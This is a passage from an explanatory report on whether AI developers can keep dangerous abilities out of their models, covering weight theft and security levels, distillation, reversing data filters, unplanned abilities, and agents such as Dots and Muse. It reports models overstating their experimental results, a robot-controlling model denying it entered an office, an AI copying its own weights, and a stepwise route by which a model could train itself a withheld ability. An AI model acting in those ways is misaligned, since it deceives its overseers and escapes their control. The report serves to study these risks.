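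A developer can attach a licence to the weights, but licences are hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use, yet Özcan and colleagues note allegations that people used its models for Chinese military purposes. Casper and colleagues focus more on staged release, in which the developer first offers limited access, watches how people use the model, and publishes the weights only later. This gives the developer a chance to discover an ability it thought the model lacked while it can still withdraw the model. Staged release can't prevent somebody from restoring a missing ability after the weights are published.

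A developer can also lose control of the weights by sharing them with a limited group. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, then one of the most capable language models, to researchers who applied for it. Within about two weeks somebody had posted the weights publicly, without needing to break into Meta's computers. RAND counts one certain case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

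### Theft and the five security levels

RAND's study mostly covers attackers who have to steal a model's weights. Drawing on interviews with 32 experts, it lists 38 ways to do this, in nine categories. Some are ordinary computer crime, such as stealing passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others involve bribing an employee, getting an accomplice hired, compromising a supplier or walking into the building. Spending more on one category doesn't make up for neglecting another. For example, a strong password system won't protect the weights if a forgotten copy is stored on a less secure machine.

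RAND then defines five security levels by the attackers that each should usually stop:

| Level | Attackers | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
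| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, and two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network for stored weights, and eight independent layers |

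In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. Engineers still had to develop some of the measures, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies to put all of them in place.

One SL4 measure limits how fast data can leave the room where the weights are stored, so that copying them takes a long time. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte, and a device on the only cable out of the room lets through one megabyte a second. Copying everything would take more than 11 days, which gives guards time to notice. But if the same cable carries the model's answers to customers, the limit allows only about 250,000 tokens a second, and a popular service might need more. Some of the experts thought this measure was extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought it was ineffective and would badly hurt legitimate use.

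They also disagreed more about strong attackers than about weak ones. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

These judgements date from 2024, and RAND warned that some attacks might become much more feasible. In AISI's later tests, a model took over a hardened network that nobody was defending for $168, which suggests that attacks that once needed a skilled team are getting cheaper. The attacker could also be the model itself, trying to copy its own weights, and it may start inside the company's network with legitimate access, like a dishonest employee. RAND's SL2 doesn't cover insiders, so a company that stops at that level would be poorly prepared for this.

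Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, is a confirmed victim of theft. In early October 2026, intruders used internal credentials to get into customer accounts and reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of them, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Later that month, intruders got into Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider. Investigators blamed the first attack on a well-known criminal group seeking money, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026).

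Losing incomplete models is less serious than losing a finished frontier model, but this was the kind of attacker that SL3 is meant to stop. The second attack also shows that a company storing its models with a host depends on the security of both the host and the host's suppliers.

### Copying a model through its answers

Somebody who can't get the weights can still copy much of what a model does. In *distillation*, a developer collects many questions *x* and a stronger model's answers *y*, then trains another model to make those answers likely. A simple version minimises this loss:

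*L* = −Σ log *q*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*)

Here *q* is the probability the imitating model assigns to the *i*th answer. Training this way is much like pretraining, except that another AI wrote the text. Developers often use distillation legitimately, for instance to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. RAND includes distillation among the 38 attacks, but most measures that protect weights do little against it, since the imitator only needs what ordinary customers get.

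In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. According to their joint advisory (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, in breach of the sellers' terms. The agencies call this the core of the companies' AI strategy and believe it has made the companies' AI development much quicker and cheaper. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations against several of these companies earlier in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

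Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from imitation, because the companies also train on a lot of other text and do their own research. In April, the White House official Michael Kratsios claimed only that distillation lets foreign companies release models that *appear* to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

Distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's outputs, copies skills better than restrictions. If the original model refuses some requests and the developer copying it keeps only the useful answers, the new model can learn the skills without the refusals. It also doesn't inherit any limits on the original's access to tools. Filtering the original's training data works better against distillation, because the original's answers can't pass on knowledge it never learned. But the developer also chooses the rest of the new model's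 training text, and if that text isn't filtered, the new model may learn the missing subject from it.

A company can look for customers who seem to be harvesting answers and cut them off. The US agencies say the accused companies spread their requests over many providers to avoid detection at any one of them. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the US government's plan to stop them will worry China's AI labs much.

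### How far behind open models are

A withheld ability can also become public without theft or imitation, if another developer builds a model that has it and publishes the weights. How soon this happens depends on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that puts the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Casper and colleagues give 6 to 12 months. By mid-2026, estimates from common benchmarks had fallen to 3 to 12 months. China has embraced open weights, and researchers think this is helping it catch up with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

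If one company withholds an ability that competitors' closed models offer, anyone may be able to download a different model with that ability within a year. No common standard prevents this. Özcan and colleagues complain that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

The estimates are less informative about any particular ability. An open model that has nearly caught up in programming may be much further behind in planning over months, for which there are few good tests. Developers can also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes the lag look shorter than it is.

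The lag between closed and open models is the time open developers take to match something a closed model can already do. If every leading company withheld an ability, open developers would have no example to learn from and no model to distil, so they would probably need longer to develop it, though nobody knows how much longer. A company can't cause this delay by acting alone.

For some months, the lag lets defenders use better models than anyone who relies on open weights. This is close to what Barak and Edelman imagined when they wrote of people using AI to protect themselves from AI. The advantage does little good if the defenders aren't using those models or if the attacker has stolen one.

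### The price of restoring filtered knowledge

Data filtering is the most durable form of withholding that remains in a copied model, so the difficulty of undoing it matters a great deal for open and stolen models. Maiwald and colleagues measured this difficulty by training protein models without viral proteins, then fine-tuning them on the proteins they had left out. They counted a model as recovered when it performed as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

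The filtered models recovered at every size, both in predicting hidden parts of viral proteins and in predicting the effects of mutations. Recovery on the first test took less than half an exaFLOP (an exaFLOP is a billion billion operations) for the model with 150 million parameters, between four and five for the 650-million-parameter model, and between 14 and 24 for the 3-billion-parameter model. For the largest model, that is only 12–20 hours on a single H100, a widely used AI chip, at a cost of $47–79.

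Training the largest model took roughly 5,700 exaFLOPs, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Undoing the filter took less than half a per cent of that. In the 650-million-parameter model, the fine-tuning closed a gap of about 0.4 in the loss on viral proteins and did slight damage elsewhere, raising the loss on non-viral proteins by at most 0.026.

This result matters for real products because developers usually release protein models with open weights, and some, including the makers of ESM3-open, rely on the same kind of filter. The cost rises with size, which is encouraging, but a medium-sized company could still afford a thousandfold increase from $80 to $80,000.

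*DETER* describes an attempt to raise the cost further. Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi, of the Swiss university EPFL, chose medicine as the subject to withhold, as Rathi and Radford had done. They took the most medical documents out of the training text, up to a fifth of all tokens, and then used some of them as a negative example. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one *suppression* step, which makes the model worse at predicting medical text. In simplified form, the step is:

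θ ← θ + *cη*∇ℓ(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, ℓ is the loss on medical text, η is the ordinary learning rate, and *c* sets the strength of the suppression. Ordinary training has a minus sign instead of the plus, because the goal is to reduce the loss.

Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on medical articles until it could predict such articles as well as a model that had trained on everything. The table shows how many million tokens this took:

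| Parameters | Document filtering alone | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning (RMU) | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, restoring the withheld ability took about twenty times as much fine-tuning with suppression as with document filtering alone, and suppression barely affected how well the model predicted ordinary text. The advantage also grew with model size, while unlearning showed no such trend. If this continues in much larger models, suppression could become a serious obstacle to restoring withheld abilities.

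For now, though, the obstacle is still small, because it is twenty times a very small number. Two million tokens is about 1.5 million words, or fifteen novels. At the speed Maiwald and colleagues assumed for their own fine-tuning, the largest model would process that much text in under a minute on one H100. The level of medical knowledge to be regained is also low, since a model this small knows little medicine even without a filter.

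The advantage also depends on the measure. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning well past that point, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions, as they had hoped, than the one with document filtering alone. But it ended up doing as well as the token-filtered model.

### Who is put off by cost and delay

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. The practical aim is to make removing safeguards difficult, though the same amount of work will be harder for some people than for others.

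For an individual, computing is likely to be the smallest obstacle, since almost anyone can afford the $80. Finding the right data is much harder, and Maiwald and colleagues point out that some people wouldn't know how to do the fine-tuning. A good filter could therefore stop many people with a grudge and ordinary computer skills. This is a real benefit because such people far outnumber companies and states.

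A company can hire people with the skills to restore a missing ability, and it can buy or collect much of the data. It is more likely to hold back because of the law, its reputation or a lack of interest. If its customers want the ability, the company may restore it openly and sell the result as an improvement.

A state with a strong intelligence service could steal an unfiltered model, gather data that nobody else has, or train its own model. Filtering would hardly slow it down, and RAND's doubts about SL5 suggest that weight security wouldn't reliably stop it either.

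An AI system trying to restore its own missing ability would face some of the same obstacles as an individual. The blog-writing agent earned about $200 in a week, enough to pay for the protein fine-tuning twice. But it would also have needed a copy of its own weights, suitable data and enough skill to run the training. Keeping the weights secure is probably the best protection, because the system can't fine-tune itself without them.

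Only the first person to undo a filter has to do the work, because they can publish the restored model for everyone else to download for free. People already share models this way after removing their refusals. Suppose 10,000 people have the means to undo a filter, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing so and publishing the result in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 63%. If a better filter reduces the number with the means to 100, the chance falls to about 1%.

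This barrier greatly reduces the risk, although a determined company could easily cross it. The risk still adds up to nearly 10% over ten years, even if computing gets no cheaper. The 100 who remain are also likely to be the best equipped, so their individual chances may be higher than average.

The value of the extra time depends on what people can finish before it runs out. If the missing ability is hacking, defenders can spend a year using models that still have it to find and fix weaknesses in important software, so an attacker who restores the ability later will find fewer weaknesses. If the missing ability is long-range planning, people would have to use the time to learn how to oversee a system that has it, and nobody knows how long that will take.

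## Abilities that arise without being granted

Developers can deliberately withhold an ability only if they know the system would otherwise have it. They choose the training text, the answers to reward and the tools to connect, but they learn what the finished model can do mainly by testing it, and customers sometimes discover an ability before they do. Rathi and Radford describe large-scale pretraining as giving models capabilities "essentially indiscriminately".

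Abilities can arise unplanned in three ways. General training can make a model good at a specialist's job that its developer never set out to teach. A model can combine hints left in its training text to work out a fact that its developer removed. And a system that can do AI research could train itself, or another model, to do what it can't do yet.

### Protein design from a general-purpose model

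OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, announced that the company's general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. For an earlier project with the biotech company Retro Biosciences, OpenAI had trained a custom model, GPT-4b micro, on proteins and information about their evolution and function.

In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 was given the three-dimensional structures of five proteins and asked to design small new proteins that would bind to them. For one target, IL-7Rα, the model proposed how a new protein might fit against it, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes that would allow that fit. Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked which candidates to make. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, 35 of the 322 designs (10.9%) bound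 to their targets, including at least one for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a program built for protein design, reported 19%, though in different experiments.

In a second test, the model redesigned the parts of existing antibodies that bind to a target. Of 182 redesigned nanobodies, which are very small antibodies, 128 still bound. The success rate was much higher than in the first test, probably because the model was altering proteins that already worked.

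GPT-6.2 could have learned about proteins from the many papers and databases on the public internet, and OpenAI may well have rewarded its models for solving problems in biology. The company claims only that the design step used no specialised biology model. The model's skill at protein design was probably a combination of biological knowledge, spatial reasoning and programming, each of which OpenAI had good reasons to improve. A developer who wanted a model without this skill would have had trouble deciding which of the three to leave out.

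### Language models at the controls of a robot

Robot control shows how fast an unplanned ability can appear. Kai Williams recounts in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026) that Google researchers in 2023 gave a language model further training on 130,000 demonstrations so it could drive a robot arm. In July 2026 Anthropic found that leading models still mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, and that they couldn't control a humanoid without an already trained controller.

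OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opened with the model's strengths in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. People noticed that Astra was also good at 3D modelling, wondered whether it could control a robot, and tried it. Williams reports that it briefly led a robot-control benchmark, ahead of models built for the purpose. But it had to pause for seconds between movements, which is far too slow for most real work.

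Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice attempts, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then made ten scored attempts in new rooms with different lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. Across all the models, though, only five dishes were put in the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and no model got all the laundry into the washing machine.

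The July and November tests connected the models to the robots differently. Anthropic had found that the connection method matters a great deal, so the real improvement may be smaller than it looks. Each score also reflects both what the model could already do and what it taught itself in five practice attempts. A company that tested the same model without practice might get a lower score and conclude that the model lacked the ability.

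It is also unclear how unplanned the ability was. OpenAI has robotics staff, one of whom made a well-known video of Astra painting a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, and outsiders can't rule out that robot data went into its training. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) describes such models more cautiously as "not built specifically for robots".

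Their own experiments point to a further problem, which is that an ability nobody planned may arrive without the safety training that planned ones received. They put five Claude models through six everyday situations designed to bring out failures, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. In writing, the models nearly always behaved well. With the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, and Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers blame many of the failures on models misunderstanding their surroundings.

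Testing can catch many such abilities before release, but only if someone thinks to test for them. For example, a company that regards its model as a programming assistant may not think to test whether it can load a dishwasher.

### Working out a fact from its traces

Filtering a subject out of the training text removes the documents about it, but not every trace of it elsewhere. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested in *Connecting the Dots* whether a language model can reconstruct a fact from such traces.

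In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on many short statements, each giving the distance between a well-known city and a place with a code name such as "City 50337". No statement said what the place was. The researchers then asked about it in a new prompt that contained no distances, and didn't let the models write out any reasoning. The models could answer that City 50337 was Paris and use this to answer other questions about it.

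A person with a map could do the same. One distance puts the place somewhere on a circle, a second usually leaves two possible points, and a third shows which is correct. The model apparently does nothing like this when it answers. Fine-tuning rewards it for predicting hundreds of distances, and the simplest way to predict them all is to treat "City 50337" as another name for a city it already knows. The model tends to learn the hidden fact during training because it helps predict the visible text.

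The same method worked with other kinds of hidden fact. A model that had seen only individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased. Another that had seen only pairs of inputs and outputs could write down the function connecting them. But Treutlein and colleagues found the inference unreliable, especially when the model was small or the hidden structure was complicated.

In a related experiment for *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught models pairs of related invented facts, for instance that one made-up person is married to another and that the second was born in a certain city. They then asked where the first person's spouse was born. Models could answer at once if both facts had appeared in the same training document. If the facts had appeared in separate documents, models could connect them when allowed to write out their reasoning, but otherwise did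 no better than guessing.

The difference probably comes from what the training rewards. In the Paris experiment, a model that has identified the city can predict every distance more easily. In the marriage experiment, combining the two facts does not make any training document easier to predict. This suggests that a model is most likely to infer a withheld fact when that fact has many consequences in the remaining text. It is less likely to infer an isolated detail, such as the exact temperature for one step of a process, than a general principle that explains many harmless observations.

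Models now routinely write out long reasoning before they answer, so being unable to do a task without that reasoning is only modest protection. However, a monitor can read the reasoning.

Inference makes it especially hard to keep a model ignorant of its own situation. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of risky economic choices without describing the choices as risky. The models then described themselves as risk-takers. A model that had learned to write insecure code described its code as insecure. Even if a developer deleted every document about how companies train AI, a model might still learn something about its training from having been through it. The facts these models learned about themselves were simple, however. Some had a hidden behaviour that only a certain trigger would set off. They could sometimes detect that they had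 such a behaviour, but they couldn't normally name the trigger.

Casper and colleagues list as open questions whether dangerous abilities can emerge from text that a realistic filter has passed as harmless, how much text that would take, and how the answer changes as models grow. The experiments so far concern a city, a coin or a short function. Reconstructing a whole field, with its thousands of facts and practical tricks, is a much larger task, and nobody has shown that a model can do it this way.

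### Building what is missing

A system that can do AI research doesn't need to infer anything, because it can run a training programme. Suppose a company has kept a model from learning to carry out plans that last for months, but the model is good at machine-learning experiments. The model could do the following:

1. Start from an open-weight model, or from a copy of its own weights.
2. Write a program that invents long practice tasks and scores them automatically, such as running a simulated shop for a year.
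3. Train the copy on these tasks, reinforcing the attempts that score well.
4. Test the result on new tasks, adjust the method and repeat.

The system doesn't need to have the ability it is building. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, couldn't have beaten the champion. The system also doesn't need to plan for months, since each round of experiments is short and a simple scaffold can keep the rounds going. It does need chips, a model to start from and a score that tracks the missing ability.

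Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model on just a few examples, or giving it more time to reason, can significantly raise its performance above what its developer advertised. Models can also build specialised tools instead of improving themselves. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's biological abilities with OpenAI's content filters off, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the model excelled at reproducing published AI tools for biology. A model that lacks a biological skill might therefore be able to rebuild a program that provides it.

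In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested how well current systems can do original AI research. It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models, which had the advantage of already knowing about the human method, did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

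This is good evidence that the older two models couldn't advance AI by themselves, but weaker evidence that they couldn't restore a withheld ability. Most withheld abilities exist in other models, and the methods for producing them are in published papers, so a system would have to follow a known method rather than invent one. The newer models' results are closer to that situation. They suggest that knowing the method helps a lot, although the models still fell short.

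A system that misjudges its own experiments and overstates the results will waste time on changes that don't work. But people who rely on its reports will also have a poor idea of what it has built.

R&D World describes similar weaknesses in agents that had six days and $3,000 to produce a piece of AI research. The agents reviewed the literature, wrote code, ran experiments and wrote papers reasonably well, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and struggled to use reviewers' comments. Their papers were rated "reject" and "strong reject".

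AI agents do much better when a number measures success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten measurable faults, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents succeeded, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

The agents in that experiment were trying to make models safer by changing their propensities, which are usually easier to change than capabilities. But the procedure is the one listed above: choose a score, try ways of training another model, and keep what improves the score. Given a score for hacking or long-range planning instead of honesty, agents could use the same skill to build a missing ability. This might not work as well, since making a small model flatter less is far easier than teaching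 it to run a company.

### Why AI research is hard to fence off

AI research is arguably the ability most worth withholding, because a system that has it may be able to produce the others. Let *d* stand for the ability to do AI research, and *R* for the resources it needs: chips, data and a model to train. In the notation Spera used for combined abilities, cl({*d*} ∪ *R*) contains every ability that the system knows how to produce by training. If a company withholds planning but grants *d* and *R*, the system lacks planning only until it trains something that can plan. Planning doesn't provide a similarly direct way to gain *d*, though a good planner might still learn AI research from books or find people to do it.

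In the self-improvement scenario discussed earlier, AI research was the one required ability, so withholding it also closes a route that no other omission closes. The difficulty is that most of the work of AI research is ordinary programming under another name:

| Ordinary programming | The same work in AI research |
|---|---|
| Making a weather simulation run faster | Making a training run cheaper |
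| Removing duplicates and errors from a customer database | Preparing training text |
| Comparing two versions of a web page on live visitors | Comparing two ways of training a model |
| Restarting jobs that crash on a group of servers | Keeping a long training run going |

So even a model whose training text contained no papers on machine learning would keep every skill in the left-hand column. Ordinary programming doesn't include deciding which idea is worth testing. Epoch AI's test and the rejected papers suggest that agents are weakest at this, so an important part of the ability seems to be missing for now. But nobody withheld that part, and it could arrive with the next round of general training, much as robot control seems to have done.

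OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement as a separate risk category, and judged that the models it released in August 2026 were below its "High" threshold. Tracking an ability is easier than withholding it, because a developer can measure a model's research skill without knowing how the model acquired it.

Withholding *R* is more promising than withholding *d*. A company can keep a system away from its own weights and from the machines that train models, and a pretraining run on tens of thousands of chips is hard to hide. Fine-tuning is much easier to hide, since anyone can rent a few chips by the hour. AI companies also have a strong reason to give their systems this access. Bengio and colleagues report in the Singapore Consensus that developers now use AI to automate major parts of their safety and oversight work. The agents that reduced deception and sycophancy at Anthropic needed a model to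 train. A company that avoids the danger by banning its systems from AI research also loses this help.

### Does useful work require dangerous abilities?

The overlap between programming and AI research may be an example of a broader pattern. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that doing seemingly harmless work well often requires dangerous abilities.

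The main example is an AI that only talks. Years ago, senior people in the field suggested to Yudkowsky and Soares that a very persuasive AI could convince politicians to ban dangerous AI development. It would need no robots or laboratory. But politicians would know its reputation and be on their guard, so it would have to predict in detail how each might react and steer the conversation towards an unlikely result. This would require a general ability to think about people and the world, and nothing would confine that ability to politicians. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the plan to training an AI to drive red cars and relying on it being unable to drive blue ones.

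OpenAI says that Astra can find unknown flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. It says this ability can help defenders find and repair weaknesses, but also calls for stronger safeguards. On one test of turning known flaws into attacks, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. No existing version of Astra has the ability to find flaws only when the software's owner is asking.

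The obvious reply is to choose work that needs less generality. *If Anyone Builds It* considers an AI that only writes proofs of mathematical statements, which a simple program then checks. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such a system might be safe, but they ask which theorem would stop somebody else from building a dangerous AI. "This AI is safe" isn't a mathematical statement, and anyone who knew how to turn it into one would already understand most of what matters. They accuse people who propose such systems of imagining a narrow AI when considering the danger and an unrestricted one when considering the benefits.

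This is a good objection to plans for saving the world with a narrow AI, but a much weaker one to the claim that a narrow AI can be useful. The argument for withholding abilities requires only a useful system, and an AI that writes proofs could be very valuable to mathematicians and engineers even if it never prevented a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Deep Blue brought no great economic change, and that people began to expect one only with ChatGPT, which is far more general. That may be right about the economy as a whole, but chess is an unfair example of a narrow task because winning at chess was never worth much.

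### AlphaFold as a counterexample

AlphaFold is a fairer test. DeepMind built it to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, a problem biologists had worked on for about fifty years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that AlphaFold's median error on a protein's backbone in the 2020 contest for such programs was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Biologists worldwide use its predictions, and two of its makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

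AlphaFold has none of the abilities that TakeOverBench's scenarios require. It learned from known protein structures and sequences, and it predicts the positions of atoms and estimates its confidence in them. It can't plan, write a program or recognise that somebody is testing it. It lacks these abilities in the strict sense, just as the weather assistant can't write an email. They stay absent even when other people have the weights, which DeepMind published. Someone who wanted an AI that makes long-range plans would gain almost nothing by starting from AlphaFold.

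So a system can be far better than people at valuable work and still lack the abilities it would need to escape, which means it is false that useful work always requires dangerous abilities. But AlphaFold had well over 100,000 known protein structures to learn from, and its predictions could be checked against measured shapes. Running a business or choosing a research question has no comparable set of examples or test of success. People also do the work that AlphaFold can't, such as deciding which protein to study and working out what its shape means. And if a general system can use a narrow one as a tool, it has the abilities of both.

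Developers may stop building narrow systems once general ones can do the same work, but for now specialised systems are still better at some tasks. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese report on another simulated robot contest, says that four leading general models beat specialised ones at following instructions and understanding space. But all four trailed a dedicated robot model on complicated movements such as opening doors and pouring.

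General models may already be overtaking specialised ones at protein design. 凤凰网 reports that, on a computational test of designing proteins around a given structural feature, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, but an unreleased OpenAI model met the requirements with 43.7% of its designs, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion. RFdiffusion dates from 2023, so this isn't a comparison with the best specialised tools, and no laboratory has confirmed the new model's designs. If the result holds up, a laboratory choosing on performance alone would pick the general model, and would also get its ability to program well and look for flaws in other people's software.

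## Keeping the restriction in place over time

Customers, companies and governments can undo a restriction without stealing weights or defeating a filter, just by deciding they would rather have the ability. Every new model, price cut or competitor gives them another occasion to reconsider. The premise that a withheld ability will stay missing is therefore partly a prediction about what people will decide.

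### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research are pessimistic about that forecast. They expect society to reach a *state of vulnerability*, in which an AI system has enough ability, resources and access to cause loss of control, or can acquire on its own whatever it lacks. They compare this state to sitting on a powder keg, because society can be in it before anything has gone wrong.

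The initial cause would be a malfunction, either misalignment or a "pure malfunction" that involves no unintended goal. For example, users found that asking GPT-2 and GPT-3 models about a certain rare string of characters could produce an explanation of the word "distribute". This matters little in a chatbot, but an equally unexpected fault could be serious in a system that runs a power grid.

The argument goes like this:

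1. AI systems will keep getting more capable, including in ways that matter for loss of control.
2. People will have more and more to gain from using these systems in important settings with wide access.
3. Companies and governments will therefore loosen their limits, or a system will find a way round them. Either would produce a state of vulnerability.
4. Sooner or later, a system in that position will malfunction.
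5. Loss of control will follow, unless other safeguards hold it off.

Stix and colleagues base the first two steps on recent progress and on the money and strategic advantage at stake. The third is partly a stated assumption ("we assume") that restricting some systems will eventually become undesirable or too difficult. For the fourth, they argue that misalignment is unsolved and that nobody could prove in advance that a system will never have a pure malfunction. The last step is precautionary, since they think people should act as if a disaster will happen because nobody can rule one out. That is a reason to prepare, but it isn't evidence of how likely a disaster is, and they give no probabilities.

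The third step is the most doubtful, because people don't always loosen a limit when they have an incentive to. Airlines would save money by flying large passenger jets with one pilot, but regulators still require two. The chance of an eventual malfunction also depends on whether the risk falls over time. If the chance of a disastrous malfunction is 1% every year, the chance of at least one in a century is about 63%. If it starts at 1% and halves each year, the chance of one ever happening stays below 2%.

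A state of vulnerability also requires enough *ability*, so withholding an indispensable ability would prevent it even if the system had very wide access. But the pressure to grant more access is also pressure to grant more abilities. A customer who wants an agent to run a department will want it to have both the passwords and the ability to plan well.

### What people let personal agents do

Evidence from 2026 supports the prediction of wider access. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* described an agent that carried out requests on its own computer and prompted the user to log in to websites. In September 2026, the company launched personal agents called Dots, which *Introducing dots* describes as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Under the principle of least privilege, a developer would instead start from a particular job and grant only the access it requires.

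Dots are OpenAI's always-on AI agents. A user can give one a standing assignment, such as watching for a rise in an internet bill, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each Dot has its own cloud computer and, with the user's permission, can read an inbox and fill in saved passwords. OpenAI also plans to give each Dot an email address. Subscribers in the United States can have a Dot pay for things, but they must approve every purchase.

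At first only people paying $100 a month could have a Dot. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (*Dots opens up*, 2026) that the feature used a lot of computing and that a limited launch would help everyone learn how people use it. Nine weeks later, on 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots to its $20 plan and to more of Europe. The company had made its models more efficient, and *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that one of the newer ones costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. Cost had been one of the main reasons for limiting access, and a restriction that depends on cost ends when the cost falls.

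OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that Dots are on by default for its largest business customers. Those customers now have to turn the agent off if they want to withhold it, whereas before they would have had to turn it on to grant it.

Forlini gives no number of users for Dots, but Meta has published figures for its own rival agent, Muse, which can browse the web, send email and book travel. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up a Muse agent in its first six weeks, and that a quarter of them used it daily. Not everyone who sets up an agent comes to rely on it. Using internal data from some weeks after the launch, The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports that just over 3 million people gave Muse an instruction at least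 once a week.

Shopping is the most common use of Muse, with an average purchase of over $200. In the first week people bought so much that Meta had to get Stripe, which processes the payments, to raise its credit limits. Those were ordinary financial limits, but they show how quickly a limit can be raised when customers reach it. Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them make a sale, so it will earn more if people let Muse buy more. Meta launched Muse in Britain in November, although Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta expands Muse to the U.K*, mentions continuing concerns about access to users' data.

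None of this amounts to a state of vulnerability. Buying the wrong television is a much smaller failure than becoming impossible to stop, and Dots still need approval to spend money. The scale of use matters more than any single purchase. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn of "monoculture", in which a few models become so dominant that a subtle flaw in one of them appears everywhere. A fault affecting one in 10,000 of Muse's roughly 2.5 million daily users would reach about 250 people on the same day.

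### One model in two forms

Anthropic's two-version release is better evidence that a company can withhold something from customers who would pay for it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how the company released one underlying model as two products in June 2026. Anyone could use Fable 5, but if they asked about certain topics in areas such as cybersecurity, a weaker model answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of those requests were harmless. Mythos 5, which had the safeguards lifted in some areas, went to a small group of companies that defend computer systems and run infrastructure.

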